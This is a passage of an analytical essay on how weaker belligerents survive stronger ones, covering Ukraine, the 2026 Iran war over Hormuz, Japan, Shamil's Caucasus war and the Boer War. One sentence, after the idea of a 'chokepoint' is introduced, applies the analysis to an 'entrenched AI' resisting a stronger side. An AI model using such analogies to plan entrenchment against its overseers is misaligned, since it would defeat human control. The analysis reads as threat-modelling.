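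The numbers for arms production are rougher. NATO estimated in 2024 that Russia was making about 3 million artillery shells a year, more than twice the combined output of the United States and Europe. Ukrainian officials said their country's arms industry could make about $1 billion worth of weapons in 2022 and $35 billion in 2025, although the government could not afford to order nearly that much.

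### Why the assault on Kyiv failed

Russia planned to defeat Ukraine in ten days and expected to annex it by August. Its security service had surveyed Ukrainians and found many apathetic and distrustful of their leaders. The planners concluded that most people would submit once Russia had removed the Ukrainian government and controlled the heating, electricity and banks.

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), written for the London defence institute RUSI, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Two of its four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and much of its data is secret, so the report describes itself as testimony rather than scholarship. Its admission that Russia fooled the Ukrainian command makes it more believable. Ukraine expected the main attack in the Donbas and kept about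 half its manoeuvre forces there. North of Kyiv, Russian troops outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1.

Russia wasted this advantage. To keep the invasion plan secret, Moscow told most units about it only 24 hours before they were to move. They set off short of fuel, food and ammunition, with maps so old that whole towns were missing. Many soldiers drove into towns with unloaded weapons because they did not expect to fight. Units crowded onto the same roads and blocked the junctions. Russia had no fallback plan if a fast advance failed, and commanders needed weeks to regain control of their troops.

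Terrain added to the Russians' difficulties. Their columns heading for Kyiv from the north-east had to cross about 200 kilometres of dense woodland. A Ukrainian tank brigade near Chernihiv fought them in the forest at ranges of 100 to 200 metres, where the Russians could not use their greater numbers and the Ukrainians' faster-loading guns mattered more. West of Kyiv, the defenders used dams to raise the small Irpin river by half a metre or more, making it a serious obstacle. The 12-to-1 ratio, like the Soviet advantage on the Raate road, included many troops who could not reach the fighting.

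Ukraine also took precautions to protect its weapons, unlike Egypt in 1967. It began moving ammunition out of its main depots a week before the invasion and dispersed its aircraft and air defences in the last hours before Russia attacked. Russian strikes hit about 75% of its fixed air-defence sites in the first two days but only about 10% of the mobile ones. At bombed airfields, Ukrainians photographed the wreckage, printed the pictures on sheets and hid aircraft underneath.

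Western intelligence helped Ukraine, but less than one might expect. American agencies predicted the invasion months ahead, and in January 2022 the CIA's director warned President Volodymyr Zelensky of a plan to seize the airport at Hostomel, outside Kyiv. But Ukraine ordered troops north only about seven hours before the invasion, and many were still on the road when it began. Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel, as the CIA had warned, and Ukrainian artillery and a counterattack drove them off the airfield.

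Two Ukrainian artillery brigades did most of the damage to Russian forces around Kyiv. Zabrodskyi and colleagues conclude that mainly Ukrainian weapons stopped the advance, although Western anti-tank missiles got more publicity. Russian planning errors were probably the largest single cause of the advance's failure. In Mariupol, where Russian commanders expected hard fighting and gave clear orders, their troops adapted quickly and took the city. But the errors around Kyiv would have mattered less if Ukraine had not resisted from the first day.

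### A war of attrition

In April 2022 Russia moved its main effort to the Donbas and relied on artillery. Ukraine had matched Russian fire for six weeks but was running out of Soviet-made shells, and by June Russia was firing ten times as much as Ukraine. A Ukrainian company holding three kilometres of front could come under fire from 6,000 rounds in a day. From then on Ukraine depended on Western weapons and ammunition, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues call the West its "strategic depth". Western aid was slow and awkward to use at first because donors sent small batches of many different guns that needed different parts and training.

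Ukraine began hitting Russian ammunition depots with American guided rockets that summer, and Russia lost the initiative. Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region in September and the city of Kherson in November. Its 2023 offensive failed against deep minefields and trenches. Russia attacked again throughout 2024 and 2025, gaining ground slowly and with heavy losses.

In October 2026 Russian forces were still fighting for the city of Kostiantynivka, which they had entered a year earlier. They had been making about 30 assaults a day near Dobropillia since August, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War expects that an advance from there to Kramatorsk, one of the main cities Russia wants, would take years if it succeeded at all.

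### Who pays for Ukraine's war

The Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, tracks what governments allocate to Ukraine, meaning aid they have delivered or earmarked for delivery. Bomprezzi, Cherepinskiy and colleagues give these totals to the end of 2024, in billions of euros:

| Donor | Military | Financial and humanitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 62 | 70 |
| United States | 64 | 50 |

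Aid from all donors totalled €267 billion, so average annual aid was nearly half of Ukraine's annual output. The aid was cheap for the donors. *Ukraine Aid* (Irto, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) estimated that European governments were spending about 0.1% of their GDP a year on it and could replace US aid by raising that to 0.21%.

The United States had allocated an average of €17.3 billion a year in military aid, but in 2025, under President Donald Trump, it allocated €0.4 billion, according to Zaikova's *Military aid to Ukraine from the US in 2025 decreased by 99%*. The Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026) reports that European military aid rose 67% above its earlier average, which left total military aid only 13% below its earlier average. Financial and humanitarian aid fell by about 5%, and EU institutions now provide almost 90% of Europe's share. A new EU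 loan of €90 billion covers 2026 and 2027. The loan helped raise military aid to €7.2 billion in June 2026, but the monthly average since the American cut-off was still only €2.94 billion, compared with €3.46 billion before, according to BSS's *Ukraine military aid surged in June despite long-term shortages* (2026).

Europe still buys many American weapons for Ukraine. In the first half of 2026, American firms received about 30% of what Europe spent on newly ordered arms for Ukraine, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026). Under a NATO scheme called PURL, allies also pay for weapons from American stocks.

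Russia also gets outside help, which reduces the advantage that Ukraine, the weaker side, gains from foreign aid. Iran sold Russia drones, North Korea sent shells and thousands of soldiers, and Chinese firms sell it electronics and machine tools. The United States did not need such help against North Vietnam.

### What happened when American deliveries stalled

The longest gap came in the winter of 2023–24, when Congress spent about six months arguing over a new aid bill. Ukrainian gunners rationed shells, and the city of Avdiivka fell in February 2024. In April General Christopher Cavoli, the American commander in Europe, told Congress that Russia was firing five shells for every Ukrainian one and would soon be firing ten. Congress passed the bill that month. The shortage made Avdiivka harder to hold, but Russia had also sent very large numbers of troops and begun dropping heavy glide bombs,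 so the city might have fallen anyway. After taking the city, the Russians advanced slowly and did not break through.

In March 2025 the Trump administration stopped sending Ukraine arms and intelligence for about a week. Russian troops retook most of the land Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region at around the same time. They had begun that attack before the pause, and a week is too short to show much about how Ukraine would fare without American help.

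The loss of new American aid lasted much longer, but its effect on the ground is hard to see. Russia advanced through 2025 but made almost no net progress in 2026, although Washington had not resumed large donations. European aid and purchases of American arms filled much of the gap, but they could not supply enough Patriot interceptors, the only weapon Ukraine has that can shoot down ballistic missiles. Factories make the interceptors slowly, and the 2026 war with Iran used up much of the world's stock. *Here's How Much Aid the United States Has Sent Ukraine* (Masters) reports that Ukraine had almost none left by mid-October. On the night of 7 November, Ukraine stopped 4 of 36 ballistic missiles.

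That October Ukraine also reported that it had lost American early warning of missile launches and that Starlink, the satellite internet service its army depends on, had slowed. Zelensky accused the United States of deliberately causing the disruptions, which American officials denied. The Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, had ordered the slowdown. Ukraine's suppliers can still choose to withdraw their support, even though they are safe from Russian attack.

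### Cheap drones

In 2022 both armies used drones mainly to find targets for artillery, and lost about 90% of them. Ukrainian volunteers and small firms then began fitting explosives to racing drones. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone like this watches through its camera and steers it into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. Each drone costs about $500, so even if only one in ten hits anything, a hit costs $5,000. That is not much more than one Western artillery shell, and a tank costs millions.

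Ukraine turned to these drones partly because it lacked shells. It made about 2 million drones in 2024, largely from Chinese parts, and planned to make more than twice as many in 2025. RUSI researchers estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

Drones have hindered attackers more than defenders. Attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground, and drones make it possible to hit vehicles gathering several kilometres behind the front before they reach it. Russian infantry therefore often advance in twos and threes, on foot or on motorcycles, and slip between Ukrainian positions. A few men can get through, but they cannot easily hold the ground or open the way for tanks. Drones have thus partly made up for Ukraine's shortage of artillery and infantry.

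Russia copied the idea within about a year. President Vladimir Putin said that his forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and would receive 1.4 million in 2024. Russia also improved on the idea in 2024, when its troops began using large numbers of FPV drones controlled through a thin optical fibre instead of by radio, which jamming does not affect. Ukraine had to copy them. A new Russian drone organisation, Rubikon, concentrated on hunting Ukrainian drone crews and their supply vehicles.

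Russia's industrial advantage has been clearest in long-range drones. Russia began firing Iranian Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities in autumn 2022, built a factory for them in Tatarstan in 2023, and was launching thousands a month by 2025. Ukraine's lead in any one design has thus lasted about a year at most. But Russian drones have not made it much easier for Russian soldiers to cross open ground, which helps explain why the front stayed still after both sides had them.

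### Strikes on Russian refineries

Ukraine has used its own long-range drones mainly against Russia's oil industry. The International Energy Agency counted an average of one refinery strike every three days in the first eight months of 2026. In October Ukraine paused for about two weeks at American request, then hit eight refineries in one week, including one at Omsk, some 2,700 kilometres from Ukraine. Navot cites a Reuters estimate that this wave put about 30% of Russia's refining capacity out of action.

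The strikes have so far had a larger measured effect on motorists than on the army. Hill (2026), in *Ukraine Update*, a newsletter that draws on the analyst Michael Bohnert, reports serious petrol shortages. At the start of November 90% of Russian filling stations had fuel, and by the end of the month only 46% had no shortage of any kind. But supplies of diesel, which military vehicles and freight need most, still met demand. Before the strikes Russia made about twice as much diesel as it used, so it can lose a lot of output before the army goes short.

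The strikes also hurt the state's finances, though it is hard to say how much. Ukraine's General Staff puts the damage to the industry since August 2025 at $13.5 billion. Russia's budget deficit reached $63 billion in the first ten months of 2026, about a third more than a year earlier, but Navot attributes this mainly to military spending. The government has since raised military spending for 2027 by 27%, so the strikes have not yet forced it to spend less on the war.

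### What Russia holds back

Putin has been reluctant to conscript Russians for the war. His government debated mobilisation in April 2022 and decided against it, even though its army had just lost heavily around Kyiv. In September, as the front near Kharkiv collapsed, he called up 300,000 reservists, and hundreds of thousands of other Russians left the country. Since then he has relied mostly on volunteers, whom the state pays very well.

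That supply may be running short. Ukraine's General Staff claims that 54,400 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in October 2026 and 68,104 in November, while Russia recruits an estimated 24,000 to 30,000 a month. Ukraine's figures may be too high, but even half the November figure would exceed recruitment. Russia still has millions of men it could call up. Smart and Pfarrer think the losses are pushing Putin towards another mobilisation, which would be politically dangerous for him.

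Russia has also avoided open war with NATO. European governments blame it for sabotage, but it has not bombed the Polish railways or German factories that supply Ukraine. North Vietnam's supply routes through China were safe for much the same reason. The donors fear escalation too, and for a long time they withheld tanks, F-16 fighters and long-range missiles.

Russia has shown no such restraint in its demands. Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026) write in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* that its negotiators in Abu Dhabi still wanted four whole Ukrainian regions, including land Russia has never captured, and a demilitarised Ukraine outside NATO. They think Putin has staked so much on the war that he cannot accept a compromise. Stalin, by contrast, had no rivals to fear and could drop his puppet government for Finland after the war had gone badly for two months.

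Another possible reason is that Putin does not know how badly the war is going, and heavy losses can persuade a leader to settle only if he hears about them. Ukrainian negotiators have said that the Russians bring maps showing Russian control of places that Ukraine holds. The Russian army apparently reports advances that never happened, sometimes of dozens of kilometres.

### Aid or adaptation?

Ukraine first needed ammunition from abroad. It had used up most of its heavy shells by the summer of 2022 and could not have made enough new ones in time. It then needed money. PISM's *The question of long-term EU support to Ukraine* cites a European Commission estimate that the country needed €71.7 billion from partners in 2026, more than a third of its annual output. Without that money, Ukraine would have had to choose between paying its soldiers and paying for almost everything else the state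 does.

Ukraine won the battle for Kyiv before much heavy Western equipment had arrived, which is some evidence that its own adaptation explains its survival. There is stronger evidence from 2026, when Russia stopped advancing even though military aid to Ukraine was lower on average than before the American cut-off. The most likely reason is Ukrainian-made drones, together with Russia's difficulty in replacing its losses.

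But foreign money pays for many of those drones. Europe allocated about €1.6 billion for drones in the first four months of 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Europe allocates nearly EUR 1.6B for drones for Ukraine*, and donors increasingly order them jointly with Ukrainian firms. *Europe steps up* (Trebesch and Nishikawa, 2026) found that by late 2025, 22% of donors' arms purchases for Ukraine went to its own industry. Without aid, Ukraine would have run out of money to adapt, and if it had not adapted, the aid would probably have bought too few conventional weapons to stop Russia, because the donors' factories were making fewer shells than Russia's. Ukraine has also found no cheap substitute for the Patriot, so Russian missiles were reaching its power stations as winter began.

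## Iran against the United States and Israel in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, after a twelve-day air war in June 2025. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states that host them. It also stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The war is not over, but Iran's government has survived more than nine months of it.

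### From the first strikes to December

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and on 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports, while Iran still kept most other traffic out of the Strait of Hormuz. On 17 June President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades. But Iran wanted other countries to recognise its control of the strait, and it planned to charge ships tolls from mid-August, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships, and the United States resumed its blockade on 14 July.

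American policy then changed direction more than once. In August the United States seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026). By the start of September American forces were bombing the Iranian coast and escorting tankers past it. Later that month negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would end its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026).

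They still had no deal in early December. On 4 December Iran's top security official said there would be "no exceptions" to its seven conditions for reopening the strait, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran had increased its attacks and disabled some vessels, while American aircraft struck missile sites along the coast. An American F-16 crashed near the strait the same day. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reported that the military blamed another American aircraft. On 7 December ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled and strikes were continuing, though far less intensely than in the first weeks.

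### What each side had, and what it lost

| Before the war | Iran | United States | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | about 90 million | about 340 million | about 10 million |
| Annual output | about $0.4 trillion | about $30 trillion | about $0.6 trillion |
| Annual military spending | about $8 billion | about $1 trillion | about $45 billion |
| Active troops | about 610,000 | about 1.3 million | about 170,000 |

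On Arreguín-Toft's index of population and troops, the United States is only about four times as strong as Iran, which is below his threshold for an asymmetric war. But its economy is about 75 times as large, and it spends more than 100 times as much on its armed forces. Money is the better measure for this war, because the two armies have hardly fought each other and the fighting has mostly involved aircraft, missiles, drones and interceptors.

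| Losses | Iran | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Khamenei, the security chief Ali Larijani and other senior officials and commanders | none |
| Deaths | more than 1,000 civilians, besides soldiers | 21 service members by mid-October |
| Weapons | much of the navy and a large part of the missile forces | large stocks of interceptors, and damage to bases |
| Money | most income from crude oil exports | $48.3 billion in military spending by November |

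The death tolls come from *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*, an October article by Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Six of the Americans died in one drone strike in Kuwait, according to CBS News.

Interceptors may be the most serious American loss. The United States has run down its stocks for the Patriot and THAAD missile-defence systems, and Froman warns that this makes it harder to maintain its forces elsewhere, above all in Asia.

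### Why killing the leaders did not stop the war

Iran had prepared for an attack on its leaders. In 2005 a planning centre of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that controls most of Iran's missiles, adopted a doctrine its planners called *mosaic defence*. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) describes it as a decentralised command structure meant to survive the kind of strikes that opened this war. A few years after adopting the doctrine, the Guards reorganised into 31 provincial commands.

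Iran's local commanders are meant to have their weapons and general instructions before a war starts, so they can keep fighting if they lose contact with the capital. Even if an attack killed the country's leaders, the local commanders would still have their orders and the means to carry them out. The US Army teaches a similar approach called mission command. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said as the war began that his country had spent two decades studying American defeats to its "immediate east and west", meaning Afghanistan and Iraq.

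The doctrine seems to have worked. Attacks on tankers began on 1 March, the day after Khamenei died. Israel later killed Alireza Tangsiri, the naval commander in charge of closing the strait, but the attacks continued for months.

But Shuker and Milburn argue mainly from the fit between Iran's doctrine and the outcome, which doesn't show that a more centralised Iran would have collapsed. Iran also replaced its leaders quickly. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and Pezeshkian survived to sign the memorandum. No foreign army was advancing on Tehran to exploit the confusion. Firing a drone at a slow tanker also takes much less coordination than the operations armies usually depend on, such as Egypt's 1973 canal crossing, which would have been very hard to run with decentralised command.

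Dispersed command probably has a drawback too, because commanders who can attack without orders from the capital may be hard to stop when the government wants a truce. Iran's attacks in July may simply have been government policy, since the government was demanding control of the strait at the time, but any force organised this way would carry that risk.

### From a few drones to the price of petrol

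Iran relied on the Strait of Hormuz to give the United States a reason to stop, since surviving the strikes did not do so by itself. The strait is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and Iran lies along its northern shore. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through it, between a fifth and a quarter of all oil shipped by sea, along with a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas.

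Iran first had to make the passage look dangerous. Thirteen merchant ships came under attack in the first four days of March, and three sailors died. Iran used missiles, drones and mines, which cost far less than a tanker, just as Ukraine's drones cost far less than a tank. By 10 October, more than 90 ships had come under attack or been seized by Iran, but only three of them had sunk.

Stephen N R points out in *Why US military might can’t end Iran war*, in Gulf News, that Iran needed only to keep shipowners and insurers unsure whether a voyage was safe. Insurance against war damage had cost 0.125% of a ship's value per passage, then rose to between 0.2% and 0.4% just before the war. By 9 March, rates had reportedly gone up another four to six times in a week.

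The cost of insurance alone is very unlikely to have stopped the traffic. A 2% premium on a $100 million tanker is $2 million, which adds only about a dollar a barrel when a large tanker carries about two million barrels. Owners probably cared more about losing ships and crews. By late April, about 2,000 ships and 20,000 sailors were stuck in the Gulf.

Oil producers then had to cut output because they had nowhere to put the oil. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), the US government's monthly energy forecast, estimated that six Gulf countries shut down 10.5 million barrels a day of production in April, about a tenth of the world's supply. From April to June, only 4.9 million barrels a day went through the strait, according to S&P Global's *US EIA raises Brent outlook to $87/b on Hormuz shipping constraints* (2026).

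In its *Oil Market Report* (2026) for March, the International Energy Agency called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. Brent crude, the usual benchmark, had cost about $63 a barrel in early January. It closed at $94 on 9 March and later peaked at $126. The price of jet fuel nearly tripled.

Several things probably kept prices from rising further. The world had built up a large surplus of oil over the previous year. IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, their largest release ever, though this would have replaced the oil missing from the strait for less than four weeks at the spring's rate of loss, about 15 million barrels a day. China cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day between February and May. Pipelines that avoid the strait carried some of the missing oil, and consumers everywhere used less.

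The closure of Hormuz hurt Americans because they pay roughly the world price for fuel, even though most of the oil that normally passes through the strait goes to Asia and the United States exports more oil than it imports. Froman reports that concern about energy prices and inflation led Trump in October to make a deal with Vladimir Putin that allowed the sale of millions of barrels of Russian diesel. The deal brought Russia money while Ukraine was bombing Russian refineries. In November Trump's party lost control of Congress in a landslide, and many commentators partly blamed the war and its effect on prices.

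It is harder to show that oil prices made Trump sign the June memorandum. The timing fits, since the strait had been nearly closed for more than three months. Brent fell as low as $69 on 2 July, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA raises third-quarter Brent forecast to $85/bbl on Strait of Hormuz disruptions*. Washington therefore had a lot to gain quickly from peace. But the United States was also short of interceptors, and the blockade gave Iran its own reasons to settle.

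### How Washington misjudged the strait

American planners had worried about the Strait of Hormuz for decades, and before the war the heads of the US armed forces warned Trump that Iran might close it. He replied that Iran would probably give in first and that the military could reopen the strait if necessary. Stalin in 1939 and Putin in 2022 had also expected their opponents to give in quickly.

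Having warships in place from the start might not have prevented the closure, although two officials familiar with the early planning, whom Shuker and Milburn cite, thought it likely would have. On 1 September, after months of bombing, American forces still struck nearly 60 targets around the strait while escorting 40 ships through it, and had to fight off drones and cruise missiles on the way. Warships could have protected some tankers in March, but probably not enough to reassure every owner and insurer.

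### How the closure weakened

Iran's hold on the Strait of Hormuz was still strong in August. *Strait of Hormuz traffic drops to seven ships* (Gnana, 2026) reported on 11 August that vessel owners were staying away, and Brent averaged $91 a barrel that month. But the United States was clearing mines and preparing a larger escort operation. Underwater drones had found more than 100 suspected mines, which contractors then dealt with. More than 17 million barrels passed through the strait on 31 August.

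The Americans had to keep bombing to keep the route open because Iran rebuilt radars, air defences and anti-ship missiles around the strait. US officials compared the work to whack-a-mole. The escorts nevertheless restored much of the traffic. In mid-October, oil shipments through the strait were about 82% of their pre-war level, and by early December the United States said it had guided out more than 4,000 ships carrying 2 billion barrels.

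Iran says ships are hitting its mines every day. The US military says there are none in the strait, and independent monitors have struggled to confirm Iran's claims. Traders seem less worried than they were in spring. CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported in late November that oil prices were slowly falling even though attacks on tankers continued.

Iran needs the Strait of Hormuz too. By early December the American blockade had turned back 163 vessels, and Iran's crude exports had collapsed. The other Gulf producers can build routes around the strait, and the United Arab Emirates expects new pipeline capacity in 2027. The EIA forecasts that most Gulf production outside Iran will return to normal by mid-2027, while Iran's exports stay low. A second closure might therefore do less damage than the first.

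### Who has come out ahead?

The case that the United States succeeded rests on the aims that Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed in the first week or so of the war. These were to destroy Iran's air force and navy, severely reduce its ability to launch missiles, and destroy the factories that make its missiles and drones. Froman thinks the war has achieved much of this. The last aim looks the least secure, because American aircraft keep returning to attack weapons and radars that Iran has rebuilt. Washington also gave a change of government and an end to Iran's nuclear programme among its reasons for the war. Iran's government is still in power, and the two sides have no lasting nuclear settlement.

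Shuker and Milburn argued in July that Iran had come out of the war with more leverage than it had before and was "dictating the terms of the peace". They note that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent delegations to Khamenei's funeral after Iran had fired thousands of missiles and drones at them. The delegations are weak evidence that the Gulf states think Iran won, because sending condolences to a dangerous neighbour commits them to little. The article also appeared on the day the American blockade resumed, and Iran's position has worsened since. In October, Froman still thought that Iran had learned to turn the strait into a powerful economic weapon, "at least for now".

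Stephen N R denies that Iran is winning, but he also doubts that American firepower can finish the war. His view fits the facts in December best. Iran has survived and can still make the United States spend heavily to keep tankers moving, but it has lost much of its military strength and most of its oil income, and it has not made Washington accept its control of the strait. Its leverage was probably greatest between March and August. In August, when the strait was almost empty, the Trump administration seemed ready to concede Iran a role in running it. By December, oil was flowing again and Trump was arguing that he did not need a deal.

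### An enemy that invaded, or did not care about oil

The United States used only part of its strength. Trump boasted on 3 December that the blockade was working "without even using major force", and he has not sent an army to take Tehran.

An invasion could probably have overthrown Iran's government, though with very heavy losses. Iran is mountainous, almost four times the size of Iraq, and has about 90 million people. An old rule of thumb calls for 20 soldiers per thousand inhabitants to hold an occupied country, which for Iran comes to 1.8 million, more than the whole active American military. The rule is crude, but it suggests that an occupier would have struggled to control the country. Provincial commands with their own weapons would have been well placed to keep fighting, so an armed movement could have survived even if the state had not.

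An enemy indifferent to oil prices would have had much less reason to sign the memorandum in June. It could have continued the bombing and the blockade, while Iran's closure of the strait hurt only other countries. Bombing alone might still not have brought down the government, which had already survived the loss of its leader and the heaviest strikes of the war. But Iran would have become steadily poorer and had little to bargain with. If the enemy had also been willing to invade, the government would probably have fallen.

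Iran's use of the strait fits none of the four factors from the earlier wars, so it is better to add a fifth offsetting factor, a *chokepoint*, meaning something the stronger side needs and the weaker side can deny it. Geography made this possible, but the closure hurt the American economy, while American forces could still fight well around Hormuz. Finland's forests, by contrast, made Soviet troops less effective on the battlefield. The United States needed affordable fuel for its voters. An entrenched AI would have no voters, but it might depend on scarce inputs of its own.

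## Weaker belligerents that were defeated

Finland, North Vietnam, Israel, Ukraine and Iran all won or survived, so these cases alone can't show why some weak belligerents succeed and others fail. Each had some advantage that made up for its lack of resources, but weak belligerents that lost may have had the same advantages. Social scientists call this problem selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain.

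Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from economics. Scholars had noticed that governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico kept trade unions under control while their economies grew fast, and many concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much larger group of developing countries from 1 to 4 on how severely they repressed labour, and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. In this larger group, slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones, and the scores explained only 7% of the variation in growth.

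Explanations of the five successes run the same risk. Chechen fighters lost in the nineteenth century despite having forests at least as useful as Finland's, and the Boers of South Africa lost despite fighting among their own people. Japan also lost its war against the United States, which it opened with a surprise air attack like Israel's against Egypt in 1967.

A handful of defeats can't show how often an advantage works either, but even one shows that it doesn't guarantee survival. If the stronger side kept failing until it took the advantage away, and then won, the advantage had probably mattered.

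### Japan, 1941–45

Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Within six months it had taken Malaya, Singapore, Burma, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. At Singapore its troops captured a garrison more than twice their number.

Japan's leaders planned to seize the oil and other raw materials of South-East Asia and defend a ring of islands around them. They did not expect to conquer the United States, but planned to inflict such heavy losses on any attempt at reconquest that Washington would negotiate. Arreguín-Toft classes Pearl Harbor as a limited-aims attack, like Egypt's in 1973. But Egypt wanted something Israel could safely give up, and two superpowers stepped in to stop the fighting. Japan had attacked one of the strongest powers in the world, and nobody could impose a ceasefire. In January 1943 President Roosevelt announced that the Allies would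 accept only unconditional surrender.

On Arreguín-Toft's index of population and troops, Japan was roughly as strong as the United States in late 1941, because it already had a large army fighting in China. Economic output was a much better predictor of the war's outcome. The United States produced between five and six times as much as Japan in 1941 and nearly eight times as much by 1944.

| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
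|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft built by the United States | 48,000 | 86,000 | 96,000 |
| Aircraft built by Japan | 9,000 | 17,000 | 28,000 |
| Japanese merchant ships built, million tons | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Japanese merchant ships lost, million tons | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Japanese merchant fleet at the end of the year, million tons | 5.9 | about 5 | 2.6 |

A long war of attrition can wear out a skilled force as well as a large one, and Japan's skill did not last. At Midway in June 1942 it lost four of the six large aircraft carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor, while the United States commissioned 17 new large carriers of a single class before the war ended. Japan also lost many of its best pilots in 1942 and 1943, and it lacked the fuel and instructors to train equally good replacements. In June 1944, near the Mariana Islands, American forces destroyed about 300 Japanese aircraft in a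 day and lost about 30.

The blockade did even more damage, because Japan had gone to war for raw materials that it had to bring home by sea. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost, and Japan made this easier by neglecting convoys until late 1943. Its imports of bulk goods fell from about 20 million tons in 1941 to 10 million in 1944, and to less than 3 million in the first half of 1945. By the spring of 1945 it was importing no oil.

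The United States gave priority to defeating Germany, so it used only part of its strength against Japan, as it later would in Vietnam. A stronger side can make a limited effort and still have unlimited aims. Japan could not inflict enough losses to change American aims, and it surrendered in August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war.

### The Murid War, 1830–59

In Chechnya and Daghestan, in the north-eastern Caucasus, three successive Muslim leaders organised the mountain peoples into a state with taxes, a regular army and some artillery. The third, Shamil, led it for 25 years. He had 20,000 to 25,000 fighters, while Russia eventually had about 200,000 troops in the Caucasus.

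Dense beech forest covered most of Chechnya. The villages had no walls, but the Chechens kept one side of each against the forest so that women and children could escape into it with the valuables at the first warning. Russian columns entering the forest faced much the same difficulties as the Soviet division on the Raate road. Shamil valued the forest enough to punish anyone who felled a tree without permission. The fine was a cow or a bull, and in the worst cases he had the offender hanged in the offender's own village.

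Tsar Nicholas I believed that the army that had beaten Napoleon could crush a few gangs. Gammer (2013), in *Empire and Mountains*, describes the result as a series of large expeditions, each meant to end the war on its own. The worst failure came in 1845, when Count Vorontsov marched 8,000 to 10,000 men to Dargo, Shamil's headquarters, and then had to fight his way back out through the forest. According to Marshall's *The Russian Army and Irregular Warfare*, the retreating force had 984 men killed and 2,753 wounded, and lost three guns and all its baggage.

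From 1846 Vorontsov cut down the forest instead. His troops built new lines of forts and settled Cossacks behind them. This pushed the Chechens up into the mountains, where they had to choose between starvation and surrender. Gammer quotes one of Vorontsov's aides, who wrote that the "system of the axe" had replaced the system of the bayonet. A beech forest takes decades to grow back, so the Russians did not have to retake the ground they had cleared.

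Shamil's defeat had other causes besides the felling of trees. Much of Daghestan is high and bare, so felling could have helped the Russians there only indirectly, by depriving Shamil of Chechen food and recruits. The Ottoman help he had hoped for during the Crimean War (1853–56) never came. When that war ended, Russia turned the large forces it had gathered in the Caucasus against him. Prince Bariatinskii, the new viceroy, attacked from three directions, and in 1859 Shamil surrendered with 400 followers left.

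Accounts differ on whether conciliation helped. An essay from the Hoover Institution credits Bariatinskii with bribing tribal leaders, restoring some of their authority and letting women and children leave besieged villages. Gammer describes a policy of force and notes that Bariatinskii rejected the tsar's suggestion of negotiating a settlement with Shamil. Both accounts can be right, because Bariatinskii could refuse terms to Shamil while offering them to his followers. Villages that had lost their forest cover probably found those offers more tempting.

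### The South African War, 1899–1902

In October 1899 two republics of Boers, farmers descended mainly from Dutch settlers, declared war on Britain and invaded its neighbouring colonies. British troops captured Bloemfontein, the first of the two capitals, in March 1900, and the surviving Boer commanders met to decide whether to surrender. They were closely divided. According to Arreguín-Toft, their faith in British decency was the deciding factor in choosing a guerrilla war, in which they would have to leave their families behind.

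The guerrillas, who fought in mounted units called commandos, got much of their food and information from Boer farms. Lord Kitchener, the British commander, therefore had his troops burn thousands of farms, destroy the crops and take the livestock. He also restricted the commandos' movement by using barbed wire and small forts called blockhouses to divide the country into what World History Encyclopedia's *British Concentration Camps in the Boer War* calls a "chequerboard".

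The British held the displaced families in overcrowded camps, where measles, typhoid and dysentery spread. The article *Concentration Camps* cites a post-war report that counted 27,927 Boer dead, 22,074 of them under 16. About a quarter of the Boer inmates died. The British put black Africans in separate camps, which held 115,700 people in May 1902, according to South African History Online. At least 14,154 people died in these camps, and perhaps 20,000.

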